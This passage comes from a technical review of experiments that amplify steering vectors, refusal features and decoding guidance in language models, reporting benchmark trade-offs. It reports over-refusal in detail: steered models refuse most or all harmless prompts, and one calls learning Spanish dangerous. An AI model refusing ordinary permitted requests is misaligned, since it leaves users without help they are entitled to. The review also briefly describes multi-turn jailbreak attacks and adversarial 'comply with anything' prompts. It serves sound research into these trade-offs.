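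The probe's score clearly stopped tracking the quality of the text. The vector and the probe both came from the activations that separate good passages from bad ones, so steering along the vector can improve the probe's score without producing good text. The 78% and 10% figures average over all layers and four vectors, and some weak settings did no harm. But one of these, applied throughout a passage, raised the share of clean continuations by only 1.8 points, which could be due to chance. Discarding passages that the probe flagged and generating new ones raised it by 14.6 points on the same contexts. The probe was useful for choosing among passages written without steering, but not for setting the steering strength.

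The results come from one small model and one novella, so η = 0.5 is not a general limit.

### Refusing harmless requests

Refusal is the clearest example of a desirable trait that can be amplified too far. Developers may want to strengthen it because a model should refuse some requests, but a model that refuses everything is useless.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, built 11 refusal directions from different kinds of prompt, including requests for help with crimes, questions that lack essential details and questions that treat the model as a person. They added each direction to Gemma-2-9B-it at layer 20. Their test had 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. This is what happened with a general safety direction:

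| Steering strength | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 25% | 85.0% |
| 30 | 97% | 59% | 69.0% |
| 60 | 100% | 99% | 50.5% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 50.0% |

Raising the steering strength from 10 to 60 blocked 5 more of every hundred harmful prompts, but also 74 more of every hundred harmless ones. All 11 directions gave the most correct decisions at 10. Since 10 was the lowest strength tested on Gemma, the best strength may be lower.

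The benefit of steering at 10 is hard to judge because the baseline is doubtful. The researchers chose the prompts so that the unsteered model would be wrong on half of each group, so at zero strength it should refuse 50% of the harmful prompts and 50% of the harmless ones. Steering at 10 would then have cut refusals of harmless prompts from 50% to 25%, which is strange for a vector that promotes refusal. But when the researchers ran Llama 3 8B at zero strength, it refused 44% of the harmful prompts and 26% of the harmless ones. Gemma's baseline could also differ from 50%, so the comparisons between nonzero strengths are more reliable. Because the researchers deliberately included difficult prompts, the 25% rate also doesn't estimate how often ordinary users would be wrongly refused.

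Joad and colleagues conclude that all the directions work like a single control knob, although many of them point in quite different ways. Much of the difference between them at a given strength comes from how quickly refusals increase as the strength rises. At a strength of 30, the share of harmless prompts refused ranged from 38% to 82%. But the crime direction at 30 and the direction for questions that treat the model as a person at 60 produced almost the same trade-off. With both, the model refused 66% of harmless prompts, and it refused 98% and 100% of harmful ones, respectively. The style of refusal varied more, from citing a policy to asking for missing details.

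Steering can also make a model refuse harmless prompts more often than harmful ones. In a test on Llama, the researchers built a direction by averaging ten sparse autoencoder features linked to crime requests. At a strength of 1.1, the model refused 98% of harmless prompts but only 55% of harmful ones. It made the correct decision on 28.5% of prompts, compared with the 50% it would have scored by refusing them all.

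Over-refusal can occur without extreme steering. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) also used Gemma-2-9B-it at layer 20. It held the 250 features most associated with harmful requests at their average value for such requests while the model read harmless questions. The model refused 8 of 50. When asked how to learn Spanish, it called language learning "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor". Features associated with questions about the model itself caused 7 refusals out of 50, with reminders that it was only a language model. Random features of matched strength caused none in 150 attempts, so the refusals came from the steered direction rather than from disturbance in general.

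The size of the effect depends on the model. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) added refusal directions while models processed prompts they would normally answer. Refusals increased most in a Llama model, moderately in a Qwen model and least in a Gemma model.

### Losing abilities without refusing

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, checked whether benchmark scores fell because the model was over-refusing the questions, and found a different cause.

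The researchers worked with Phi-3 Mini, a small model that already had extensive safety training. To find a refusal feature, they asked it how to make a Molotov cocktail and recorded which features were active while it refused. They then tested these candidates and kept the one that most consistently increased refusals. They clamped this feature at layer 6, fixing its activation at a chosen value instead of adding a multiple of its direction. The table shows the results for clamp values of 10 and 12. WildGuard includes prompts disguised to trick a model, and XSTest includes innocent questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

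| Measure | No steering | Clamp at 10 | Clamp at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe WildGuard prompts refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 21.6% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K accuracy (maths) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

The trade-off worsens quickly as steering strength rises from 10 to 12. Correct refusals on WildGuard rose by 5 points, but wrongful refusals rose by 28 points and the maths score fell by 34. O'Brien and colleagues describe 10 as the best balance, but a model that refuses four in ten safe WildGuard prompts would frustrate many users.

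The paper reports no refusals on the benchmarks. The model gave wrong answers instead, and the paper describes its text as still coherent overall. On MMLU it chose option C much more often than any other. This resembles the fixed output that theory predicts for very strong steering, although its 36% accuracy was still above the 25% expected from chance. Accuracy fell in every broad subject area, including topics such as maths that give a model no reason to refuse.

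The damage does not seem specific to safety features. When the researchers amplified a feature for Western philosophy, benchmark accuracy could fall even further than with the refusal feature. The model brought philosophy into unrelated answers and credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. In Llama 3.1 8B, clamping a refusal feature to 2.5 also had mixed effects, raising refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts from 60% to 80% but lowering maths accuracy from 79% to 61%. The dictionary for Phi-3 Mini had only 24,576 features, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a larger one might contain more precise features that do less damage.

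A system prompt is a simpler alternative to steering, and one that told Phi-3 Mini to consider safety left its benchmark scores almost unchanged. In a set of multi-turn attacks that lead a model step by step towards harmful content, the average success rate was 56% with no defense, 33% with the feature clamped at 12 and 29% with the system prompt. Steering at 12 gave about the same protection against these attacks, but it cut the model's maths score by more than half. The system prompt did worse than steering on unsafe WildGuard prompts, refusing 70%, and it wrongly refused more prompts on XSTest (55%).

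### Choosing a strength when the judge sees only the trait

A refusal count can rise while the output becomes useless. Khan and colleagues measured how strongly they had to amplify individual refusal features before Gemma, Llama and Qwen models refused 10 percentage points more often. They tried strengths up to 20 and counted refusals by keyword. Most features in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model reached the threshold at a strength between 2 and 5.

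To keep broken text out of the count, they discarded responses that had fewer than five tokens, repeated a token more than 15 times in a row, or were very improbable under the unsteered model. This removed about 24% of responses at layer 20. They left layer 24 of the smaller Gemma model out of their main analysis because so many responses there had collapsed. In a reliability check, the keyword count detected only 57.5% of refusals. They did not measure side effects, so the lowest strength that increases refusal is not necessarily safe.

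Discarding bad responses can make a strong setting look better than it is. Suppose 80 of 100 responses are gibberish and 18 of the other 20 are refusals. The refusal rate is 90% among the readable responses but 18% overall. Unscored responses cause a similar problem in the *Typhoon* sweep, where the judge declined to rate any text from some of the strongest settings, so the coherence averages omit some of the worst output. Reporting the number of discarded responses beside each score would avoid this.

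The rule for picking a steering strength can also ignore whether the model has broken down. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered two models to change their sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It tried strengths up to 5,000 in Gemma and 500 in Qwen, whose activations are smaller. For each vector, it chose the strength that moved sycophancy furthest from the average effect of ten random vectors at the same strength. This comparison separates the vector's own effect from the effect of adding any vector at that strength. The researchers flagged settings where the model had broken down, but they did not use these flags when choosing the strength.

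Other studies require a minimum level of coherence. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) searched strengths of roughly 1 to 5 at two layers and chose the highest trait score among settings with a mean coherence of at least 75. It first tried whole numbers on five questions per setting, then searched around the best one in steps of 0.1. With so few questions, chance could easily determine which of two neighboring values scores higher. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) adjusts each steering method until its coherence is 80 and then compares trait scores, so a method can't score higher just by steering more strongly.

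A minimum coherence score rules out gibberish, but it does not test unrelated abilities or responses to harmless requests. Either rule could accept a setting like the one that more than halved Phi-3 Mini's maths score, because wrong answers can be coherent. Refusals can be coherent too, so a model that declined to explain how to learn Spanish could score well for both refusal and coherence.

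## Experiments that raise guidance strength at decoding

With guidance decoding, researchers can change the guidance strength λ without retraining or editing a model. A little amplification often helps, but the useful range varies widely. Accuracy on maths problems can drop below its unamplified level by λ = 2, while some multiple-choice scores are still improving at λ = 4. Only two of the studies below contrast an aligned model with its base model, so the rest apply to alignment only by analogy.

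### Summaries and rewriting with DeRa

Liu and colleagues first tested DeRa, their logit-mixing method, with a deliberately poor reward. They fine-tuned a small T5 model to summarize news articles, then used reinforcement learning to reward any output between 40 and 50 tokens long. A model could earn the full reward by copying the article and cutting it off at the right length. As λ rose, the mixed model hit the target length more often, but its summaries won fewer comparisons against the base model's, as judged by PaLM 2. Models retrained with a weaker KL penalty showed the same two trends, so the decline came from the reward, not the mixing.

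For the second task, Liu and colleagues trained a larger T5 model to summarize Reddit posts, using a better reward model fitted to human preferences. They tried λ = 0.5, 0.67, 1, 2, 5 and 10, retrained the model at the KL penalty matching each λ, and had PaLM 2 compare summaries of 1,000 posts. The win rates of the mixed and retrained models agreed well, even above λ = 1, and some mixed models with λ above 1 beat the aligned model. When they trained with DPO instead, at the same nominal penalty, the best λ was below 1. Whether amplification helps or hurts can therefore depend on the training method, even on the same task.

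The mixed and retrained models agreed less closely on pairwise accuracy than on win rate. Pairwise accuracy is how often a model gives a higher average log-probability per token to the summary that people preferred. The models' scores were similar at small λ, but the gap widened as λ increased. Unlike win rate, which depends on the summaries a model writes, pairwise accuracy depends on the probabilities it gives to fixed texts, including ones it would rarely write. DeRa may therefore predict the quality of a retrained model's output at large λ without matching its probabilities.

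In the third task, a version of PaLM 2 had to rewrite a list of arguments for and against a proposal as natural prose, without adding any new content. The reward model had learned from human labels to detect invented content. Liu and colleagues illustrate the results with arguments about student debt:

- At λ = 0.011, which is almost the base model, the text included an invented claim that the debt falls hardest on low-income borrowers.
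- At λ = 2, it presented both arguments in ordinary prose and added nothing.
- At λ = 5, it copied the arguments word for word and inserted stray fragments such as "text20".

Copying is an easy way to earn this reward, because a copy contains nothing invented. The reward doesn't explain the stray fragments, which may be tokens that had a very low probability under both models but an even lower one under the base model, like "NetMessage" in the earlier example. These are single examples, so they illustrate the failures but don't show which guidance strength works best. The reinforcement learning also used only 60 training prompts, so overfitting is a real possibility.

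### One aligned model on several benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues show in more detail how the optimum varies between measures. In addition to the maths and TruthfulQA results for a Qwen model described earlier, they used a judge model to score open-ended answers on AlpacaEval, on MT-Bench and on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests.

| Model and measure | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.5 | λ = 2 |
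|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Arena-Hard win rate | 3.6% | 14.0% | 24.4% | 29.8% | 34.3% |
| Llama 8B, AlpacaEval length-controlled win rate | 3.1% | 12.2% | 20.5% | 22.0% | 20.9% |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K accuracy | 57.0% | 60.1% | 60.7% | 57.9% | 54.7% |
| Qwen 7B, Arena-Hard win rate | 8.3% | 30.5% | 45.1% | 50.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen 7B, MT-Bench first turn | 7.43 | 8.17 | 8.21 | 8.48 | 8.51 |
| Qwen 7B, MT-Bench second turn | 7.01 | 7.53 | 6.70 | 5.94 | 5.58 |

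For the Llama model, the best λ tested was 1 for maths, 1.5 for AlpacaEval and 2 for Arena-Hard. Longer answers may account for some of the continued rise on Arena-Hard, since the raw AlpacaEval win rate also rose slightly between λ = 1.5 and λ = 2 while the length-controlled rate fell.

As λ rose, the Qwen model got better at answering a first question but worse at answering a follow-up, where its score fell from 6.70 at λ = 1 to 5.58 at λ = 2. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the preference data, which contained only single-turn conversations. To test this, they gave the base model an extra pass over multi-turn demonstrations before preference training, and the second-turn score then fell only from 7.39 to 7.06 over the same range. Lowering λ during the conversation also helped, and the original model scored 7.71 on the second turn with λ = 2 for the first answer and 0.3 for the second.

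### A large model against a small one

In the GSM8K results of O'Brien and Lewis described earlier, only the largest expert did worse at λ = 2 than with no contrast (λ = 1). The three smaller experts, paired with the same amateur, still did better. The 30-billion-parameter model, for example, solved 42.0% of the problems at λ = 2, compared with 35.2% at λ = 1. O'Brien and Lewis suggest that a strong contrast is riskier when the expert and amateur are further apart.

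A closer amateur is not necessarily better. At λ = 1.5, contrasting the largest expert with a fully trained 7-billion-parameter amateur lowered the expert's accuracy from 51.0% to 49.9%. Using a checkpoint of that amateur from a tenth of the way through training instead raised accuracy from 51.0% to 57.0%. An amateur seems to be useful when it lacks the skill being tested, because the difference between the models then contains that skill.

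This would explain several of the method's limits. Contrast did not improve the largest expert's score on MATH, a much harder set of problems that the expert mostly failed with or without contrast. It gave no consistent benefit on GSM8K when the prompt did not show worked reasoning. On TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts, the score fell from 72.2% to 69.9%.

O'Brien and Lewis also checked 100 GSM8K answers by hand at λ = 1.5. Contrast reduced missing steps from 22 to 20 and misunderstandings from 24 to 21, but arithmetic errors rose from 4 to 8. These numbers are small, but contrast also gave no benefit in a separate test on bare arithmetic. A maths score can therefore rise while one of the skills it depends on gets worse.

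### Late computation against early computation

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free*, contrasted predictions from a single model. A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times before choosing a token, and each pass produces a usable prediction. Their method, LoopCD, pushes the final prediction away from the first pass's. Its strength ω equals λ − 1 if the first pass takes the place of the base model. LoopCD amplifies whatever the extra passes changed, rather than the difference between an aligned model and its base model.

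Ouro-1.4B, a model with four passes, had a narrow range of useful guidance strengths when it had to write out answers. On GSM8K, λ = 1.3 raised accuracy from 75.8% to 77.5%, but accuracy fell 8 points below the unguided level at λ = 1.8 and 20 points below it at λ = 2. On HumanEval, a coding test, the losses at the same strengths were 10 and 22 points. Multiple-choice accuracy stayed above the unguided level over a much wider range and peaked near λ = 1.5.

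Liu, Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference to compounding errors. A multiple-choice test compares answers that are already written, but a model that writes its own answer has to continue from every bad token. If, at each token, guidance had a 0.2% chance of introducing an error that ruins the answer, it would ruin about 18% of 100-token answers.

Length alone can't determine the limit, however. LoopCD at λ = 1.5 raised the accuracy of a reasoning version of Ouro-2.6B from 61.9% to 70.6% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition whose problems need long solutions. The reasoning models were trained differently from those in the GSM8K sweep, and the researchers sampled their solutions instead of always taking the most likely token. Either difference could have widened the useful range of λ.

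The multiple-choice results also show how overshoot begins. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, raising λ from 1.5 to 2 increased the share of Ouro-1.4B's answers that guidance changed from 6.6% to 9.0%. Among the fifth of questions where the model was least confident, the accuracy gain fell from 6.4 points to 3.9, so the additional changes did more harm than good. A variant that weakens guidance wherever the model is confident kept its gains even when its maximum strength was set to values at which a fixed strength overshot.

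### Which token the contrast favors

Contrast helps a correct token only if it raises that token's logit by more than its rival's. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, study this condition in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. For each token, let Δ be its logit in the main prediction minus its logit in the prediction used for contrast. If A is the right answer and B is a wrong one, then

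new lead of A over B = old lead + (λ − 1)(Δ_A − Δ_B)

Suppose a photo shows a keyboard but no mouse. The model gives "keyboard" a logit of 1.5 and "mouse" a logit of 2.0, because the two objects often appear together. With a blurred copy of the photo, the logits are 0.5 and 1.8. The gap between the original and blurred logits is 1.0 for "keyboard" and 0.2 for "mouse", so each unit of λ raises the logit of "keyboard" by 0.8 relative to "mouse". If these are the only two options, the probability of "keyboard" rises from 38% at λ = 1 to 57% at λ = 2 and 87% at λ = 4. If the gaps were swapped, it would fall to 21% at λ = 2. Both logits rise with λ in either case, so the probability of the right token increases only if its gap is larger than the other token's.

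As the guidance strength λ rises, which of two tokens scores higher can change only once. A benchmark score can still rise and then fall, because contrast pushes toward the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others, and the answers change at different values of λ.

Chen and colleagues tested four contrast methods on 2,000 photos. For each photo, LLaVA-1.5-7B had to pick which of five objects was present. It was right 71.1% of the time without contrast.

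| Method | What it changes to create the contrast | Questions where contrast favored the right answer | Accuracy at λ = 2 | Accuracy at λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | the image | 41.6% | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| SID | the internal representation of the image | 74.7% | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| ICD | the instruction | 93.6% | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| AvisC | the internal representation of the image | 98.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% |

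Raising the guidance strength improved the two methods that most consistently favored the right answer and made the other two worse. Consistency mattered more than the average size of the push towards the right answer. SID's average push was about three times as large as ICD's, but on some questions SID pushed hard in the wrong direction. At λ = 2, SID corrected 288 answers and spoiled 81, while ICD corrected 135 and spoiled 8. Only two strengths were tested, so the best strength for each method is unknown.

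The condition is less exact for answers of several tokens. Liu, Zheng and colleagues give the example of a question asking which natural disaster leaves a narrow path of destruction through a forest. Between the first and last passes, Ouro-1.4B's log-probability per character rose by 0.90 for "a tornado" and by 0.32 for "an earthquake", but "an earthquake" still led by 0.008. Guidance at λ = 1.5 put "a tornado" ahead by 0.029, while from the gaps alone we would expect a lead of about 0.28. The two passes differed more on "a tornado", so the error of token-by-token mixing described earlier cancelled most of the expected gain.

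### Safe prompts against harmful ones

A single model can supply both predictions if it receives two different prompts. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Contrastive Decoding*, trained one prompt to make a model refuse harmful requests and another to make it comply with anything. The prompts are strings of learned vectors instead of words. The method then computes

z = z_safe − α·z_harmful

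We can convert this α to the λ scale. Dividing the formula by 1 − α gives the usual mixture with λ = 1/(1 − α), with the harmful prompt in place of the base model. Dividing all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change which token is most likely, and Zhao and colleagues always chose that token, so their α = 0.5 is equivalent to λ = 2, and α = 0.4 to about 1.67. As α approaches 1, λ grows without limit.

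Across seven models and five sets of harmful requests, the average share of harmless responses was 71% with an ordinary safety prompt and 92% with the contrast at α = 0.5. When Zhao and colleagues increased α in two models with little safety training, the share of harmless responses rose and then fell. They attribute the fall to large values of α also suppressing useful tokens that both prompts make likely, and they recommend an α of 0.4 or 0.5.

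The result also depends on the positive side of the contrast, because moving away from harmful behavior was not enough to produce safe behavior. One Llama model gave harmless responses to 96% of the requests in AdvBench with the full method, but only 18% when the trained safety prompt was replaced with no prompt.

On ordinary requests, win rates against an older OpenAI model barely changed for two of the three models tested but fell from 92% to 85% for the third. These requests would not reveal whether a model had started to refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous.

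### With and without the prompt

Classifier-free guidance amplifies the effect of the whole prompt. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* compared guidance strengths of λ = 1.5 and λ = 1 in 15 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA families. At λ = 1.5, every model was more accurate at predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA), by about 5 to 15 points, but less accurate at identifying what an ambiguous word refers to (WinoGrande). TriviaQA scores fell in all four LLaMA models, from 56.0% to 52.7% in the smallest.

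The LAMBADA gains make sense because each passage contains the clues to its last word. A trivia question contains little of the knowledge needed to answer it, so a stronger focus on the question may not help. This doesn't explain the decline on WinoGrande, where the clues are also in the text, and the researchers could not explain it either.

In tests of two chat models on GSM8K, low guidance strengths increased both accuracy and the share of responses with a readable final answer. At high strengths, the answers remained readable but more of them were wrong, so a check for correct formatting would have missed the overshoot.

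Much stronger guidance may work when the goal is a change of style. In one example at λ = 5, GPT4All, instructed to be enthusiastic, began with "Oh my goodness!" and gave a coherent account of the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

### What determines the useful range

The table below puts some of these results on the λ scale.

| Work | Contrast | Task | Better than λ = 1 at | Worse than λ = 1 at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
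| Zhu and colleagues | aligned and base, Llama 8B | Arena-Hard | 1.5, 2 | – |
| Zhu and colleagues | aligned and base, Llama 8B | GSM8K | – | 1.5, 2 |
| O'Brien and Lewis | 65B and 1.5B models | HellaSwag | 1.5, 2 | – |
| O'Brien and Lewis | 65B and 1.5B models | GSM8K | 1.25, 1.5 | 2 |
| Liu, Zheng and colleagues | last and first pass, Ouro-1.4B | GSM8K | 1.3 | 1.8, 2 |
| Chen and colleagues | AvisC | identifying objects | 2, 4 | – |
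| Chen and colleagues | VCD | identifying objects | – | 2, 4 |

With the same two models, the limit on guidance strength was lower for written maths than for HellaSwag or Arena-Hard. One wrong number can ruin a maths solution. HellaSwag requires only a choice between fixed answers, and Arena-Hard requires long answers, but many wordings can satisfy the judge.

The choice of which two predictions to contrast matters at least as much. VCD and AvisC used the same model on the same questions, yet at λ = 4 one lost 8 points and the other gained 16. The pair also determines how much each unit of λ changes the output. On a sample of HellaSwag texts, λ = 2 moved the predictions of Huginn, another looped model, nearly twice as far from their unguided values as it moved those of Ouro-1.4B. For generating answers, LoopCD used a weaker setting for Huginn (1.2) than for Ouro-1.4B (1.3). Some differences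 in the useful range of λ may therefore disappear if we measure guidance strength by how far the output distribution moves.

There is less evidence about the sampling method. O'Brien and Lewis, Zhu and colleagues, and Zhao and colleagues took the most likely token when they compared strengths, while DeRa samples tokens at random from the mixed distribution. These studies also used different tasks and models, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of sampling. LoopCD found that part of its contrast only scales up the final logits. Scaling them up makes random sampling more predictable but doesn't change which token is most likely, so the same λ can have different effects under the two methods.

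A plausibility rule may also extend the range. Chen and colleagues found that adding one, without changing the contrast, reduced the number of invented objects in image captions for all four methods. O'Brien and Lewis found that the exact cutoff made little difference below λ = 2. It could matter more at higher strengths, because very unlikely tokens then have a better chance of being chosen. DeRa's formula has no such rule, which may be why stray fragments appeared in its output at λ = 5.

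## Experiments that compare coefficients across spaces

A sweep in one space finds the best coefficient in that space's own units, so comparing weights, activations and logits requires amplifying in more than one of them under the same conditions. A few studies have done this for two spaces at a time. Steering vectors and weight changes trained towards the same trait gave curves of similar shape. Mixing logits worked better than mixing weights in one chat model, but neither was consistently better in four small fine-tuned models. The same coefficient can have very different effects in different spaces, so these comparisons also need a common scale.

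### Weight changes and steering vectors on one axis

The study by Xu and colleagues compares three kinds of intervention in a single layer. The layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W and adds a constant vector b. Each intervention fits the formula

h_next = (W + m·ΔW)·h + (b + m·Δb)

where m is the coefficient. For a weight change, m corresponds to λ, with the unmodified chat model at 0. For a steering vector, it corresponds to the steering strength s. The third kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), is a weight change made by multiplying two thin matrices, B and A, which limits it to a few directions. The last column of the table is for a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs.

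| Intervention | What it adds to the layer's output | Numbers to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Full weight change | m·(ΔW·h + Δb) | about 16 million |
| LoRA of rank 4 | m·B·A·h | 32,000 |
| Steering vector | m·Δb | 4,000 |

Xu and colleagues intervened at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and layer 14 of Qwen-2.5-7B. They trained each intervention on questions about psychopathy, questions about power-seeking and ten concepts from AxBench. None of these interventions is the difference between an aligned model and its base.

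Their preference and utility scores, described earlier, come from two answers to each question, one with the trait (A₊) and one without it (A₋). They assume that each answer's probability is the chance of a valid answer, P(u), times the chance of that side of the trait:

P(A₊) = P(u)·P(+) and P(A₋) = P(u)·P(−), with P(+) + P(−) = 1

Dividing the first by the second removes P(u), and adding them leaves only P(u). This gives

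preference log-odds = log P(A₊) − log P(A₋)

utility log-odds = log[P(u) / (1 − P(u))], with P(u) = P(A₊) + P(A₋)

Suppose the two answers have probabilities of 2% and 8% before steering, and 3% and 1% after it. Preference rises from −1.4 to 1.1, but utility falls from −2.2 to −3.2 because the total probability drops from 10% to 4%. When the two answers differ in length, Xu and colleagues optionally use the average loss per token, which no longer gives a true probability. For instance, if both answers have a typical per-token probability of 0.6, P(u) is 1.2 and the utility formula fails.

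For all the interventions, the preference curve had a straight section and utility peaked near m = 0, as described earlier. The straight section is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough range. The utility peak is more informative, but the unmodified model was not always exactly at the peak, since a slight push in one direction or the other sometimes raised utility.

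The researchers also scored written answers on the AxBench concepts, using the benchmark's harmonic mean, which ranges from 0 to 2. They trained each intervention either to imitate demonstrations or to optimize a preference objective called RePS.

| Intervention | Gemma, demonstrations | Gemma, RePS | Qwen, demonstrations | Qwen, RePS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight change | 1.45 | 1.64 | 1.13 | 1.42 |
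| LoRA | 1.52 | 1.65 | 1.32 | 1.40 |
| Steering vector | 1.45 | 1.56 | 1.58 | 1.64 |

The steering vector was clearly best in Qwen, while LoRA was slightly ahead in Gemma. The method for finding the vector mattered more than the space, since an untrained difference-of-means vector scored only about 1.0 in both models. The test set had just eight examples for each of the ten concepts, so small differences mean little.

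### What the fitted curves prove

Xu and colleagues explain these shapes with the idea of a manifold, the region that a model's activations normally occupy. Later layers learned to process activations from this region, so they should become less reliable when steering pushes activations out of it. The formula for the remaining reliability, or validity, is

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−p)

with separate values of m₀, L and p for positive and negative m. Validity is 1 at m₀, where the push crosses the manifold, and falls towards 0 on either side. L sets how far the push can go before validity falls much, and p sets how fast it falls after that. The two log-odds are then

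preference = (a·m + b)·D(m) + c

utility = d·D(m) + e

where a to e are constants fitted to the data. A stronger push raises preference through a·m but lowers validity, while utility depends only on validity.

The formula is very flexible. The table shows a·m·D(m), the part of preference that grows with the push, for a = 1, m₀ = 0 and L = 100.

| m | p = 0.25 | p = 0.5 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
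| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 8.4 | 7.1 | 5.0 |
| 30 | 16.9 | 9.5 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 31.5 | 10.0 | 1.0 |

Depending on p, preference can keep rising, level off or fall back, so the formula would fit any of these outcomes. Each preference curve also has up to nine adjustable constants, so the good fits are not surprising. R², the share of variation that a curve explains, was above 0.95 for most preference curves and at least 0.96 for every utility curve.

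As a harder test, Xu and colleagues fitted the constants on training questions and used them to predict the curves for test questions. For steering vectors, the preference R² was between 0.65 and 0.99 in 17 of 18 cases. For weight changes on AxBench, it was negative in all four cases and as low as −12, which is much worse than predicting the average every time. A predicted curve with the right shape can still have a negative R² if it is too high or too low, which is likely with such small test sets. Xu and colleagues suggest that weight changes transfer less well because their effect depends on the input.

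Even perfect predictions would not confirm the manifold explanation, because the study infers validity from the same curves that validity is supposed to explain, rather than measuring how far the activations are from the manifold. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived a similar loss of ability, which grows quadratically at first and then levels off, from changes in token probabilities and normalization, without assuming a manifold. A better test would compare two pushes of equal size, one that stays among normal activations and one that leaves them. If the manifold explanation is right, the second should do much more damage. The explanation has still been useful, because it led to SPLIT, a training method that aims to delay the loss of utility.

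### Logits against weights in Zephyr

Liu and colleagues mixed the released aligned model Zephyr-7B beta with its base model in two ways, first by combining their logits and then by combining their weights. For each method, they set λ to 11 values from 0 to 2 and scored every version on MT-Bench.

With logit mixing, the score at λ = 1 was already close to the best, so raising λ further could improve it only slightly. Weight mixing scored worse, which Liu and colleagues call a "performance penalty". Both methods give the same models at λ = 0 and λ = 1, so the penalty must come from values between or beyond these.

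The logit score was still close to its peak at λ = 0.5, so Liu and colleagues retrained Zephyr with the matching KL penalty, which is twice the original.

| Measure | Base model | Retrained to match λ = 0.5 | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | – | 7.23 | 7.37 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 36.5% | 30.0% | 12.7% |
| TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 54.7% | 57.5% |
| Average of six benchmarks | 59.8% | 61.6% | 59.2% |

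The retrained model scored only slightly lower than the aligned model on MT-Bench and TruthfulQA, and more than twice as high on maths. For someone who needs both chat and maths, the released model had already overshot at λ = 1.

Zheng and colleagues extrapolated the weights of the same model to λ = 1.1, and its MT-Bench score rose from 7.02 to 7.06. This doesn't contradict the other sweep, which tested no value between 1.0 and 1.2. They used a reward model to select λ, and 1.1 was the smallest candidate, which also suggests an optimum close to 1. The gain of 0.04 is too small to be conclusive, because the two teams' scores for the unmodified aligned model differ by 0.35.

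The maths results are harder to reconcile. Zheng and colleagues found that Zephyr's GSM8K score rose from 11.4% to 27.3% at λ = 1.1, even though preference training had lowered the score and amplification should have lowered it further. The aligned model may often have given its final answer in a format that the scoring software missed, and the small weight change may have altered that format. If so, the benchmark is a poor measure of how either method affects maths ability.

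### Extrapolation and contrast together

Tao and colleagues' method, EpiCoDe, amplifies in both spaces. They designed it for tasks with little training data and tested it on Chinese legal questions, maths problems and logic puzzles. They fine-tuned four models on each task for two epochs and saved a checkpoint after each epoch. The first checkpoint serves as the base model and the second as the aligned model, although both learned from demonstrations instead of preferences.

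EpiCoDe extrapolates the weights past the second checkpoint, then contrasts the extrapolated model's logits with those of the second checkpoint:

θ_ext = θ₂ + μ(θ₂ − θ₁)

z = z_ext + c(z_ext − z₂)

Here μ is λ − 1 for the weights, and c is the strength of the contrast. Tao and colleagues also tested extrapolation alone, which amplifies the difference between the two checkpoints in the weights, and contrast alone, which amplifies the same difference in the logits. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three tasks and ten training runs.

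| Model | Fine-tuned | Weights only | Logits only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.8% | 50.5% | 50.2% | 50.8% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 52.2% | 53.1% | 52.6% | 53.5% |
| Qwen2 7B | 64.3% | 65.0% | 65.3% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.7% | 55.8% | 57.7% | 58.5% |

Weight extrapolation did better in the first two models and logit contrast did better in the other two. Both had their largest effect on similar questions. On the third of legal questions that needed the longest answers, weight extrapolation gained 0.7 to 1.7 points and logit contrast gained 1.4 to 2.0. Both usually helped much less on the third with the shortest answers.

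The combination of extrapolation and contrast had the highest average for every model. It beat ordinary fine-tuning in 117 of 120 runs, compared with 102 for extrapolation alone and 95 for contrast alone. Its lead over extrapolation was statistically significant in 7 of the 12 model-task pairs.

On the logic puzzles, the best values of μ were surprisingly small, between 0.001 and 0.008 for three models and below 0.001 for the larger Qwen model. Three of the four models did worse with values from 0.1 to 0.8 than with no extrapolation, whereas many preference-trained models improved in this range.

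With μ between 0.0001 and 0.0008, the larger Qwen model's accuracy rose from 66.7% to 67.2%. This gain is hard to explain, because steps this small add less than a thousandth of the weight change from the second epoch, and by the first-order argument they should have almost no effect. Some of the gain may be chance.

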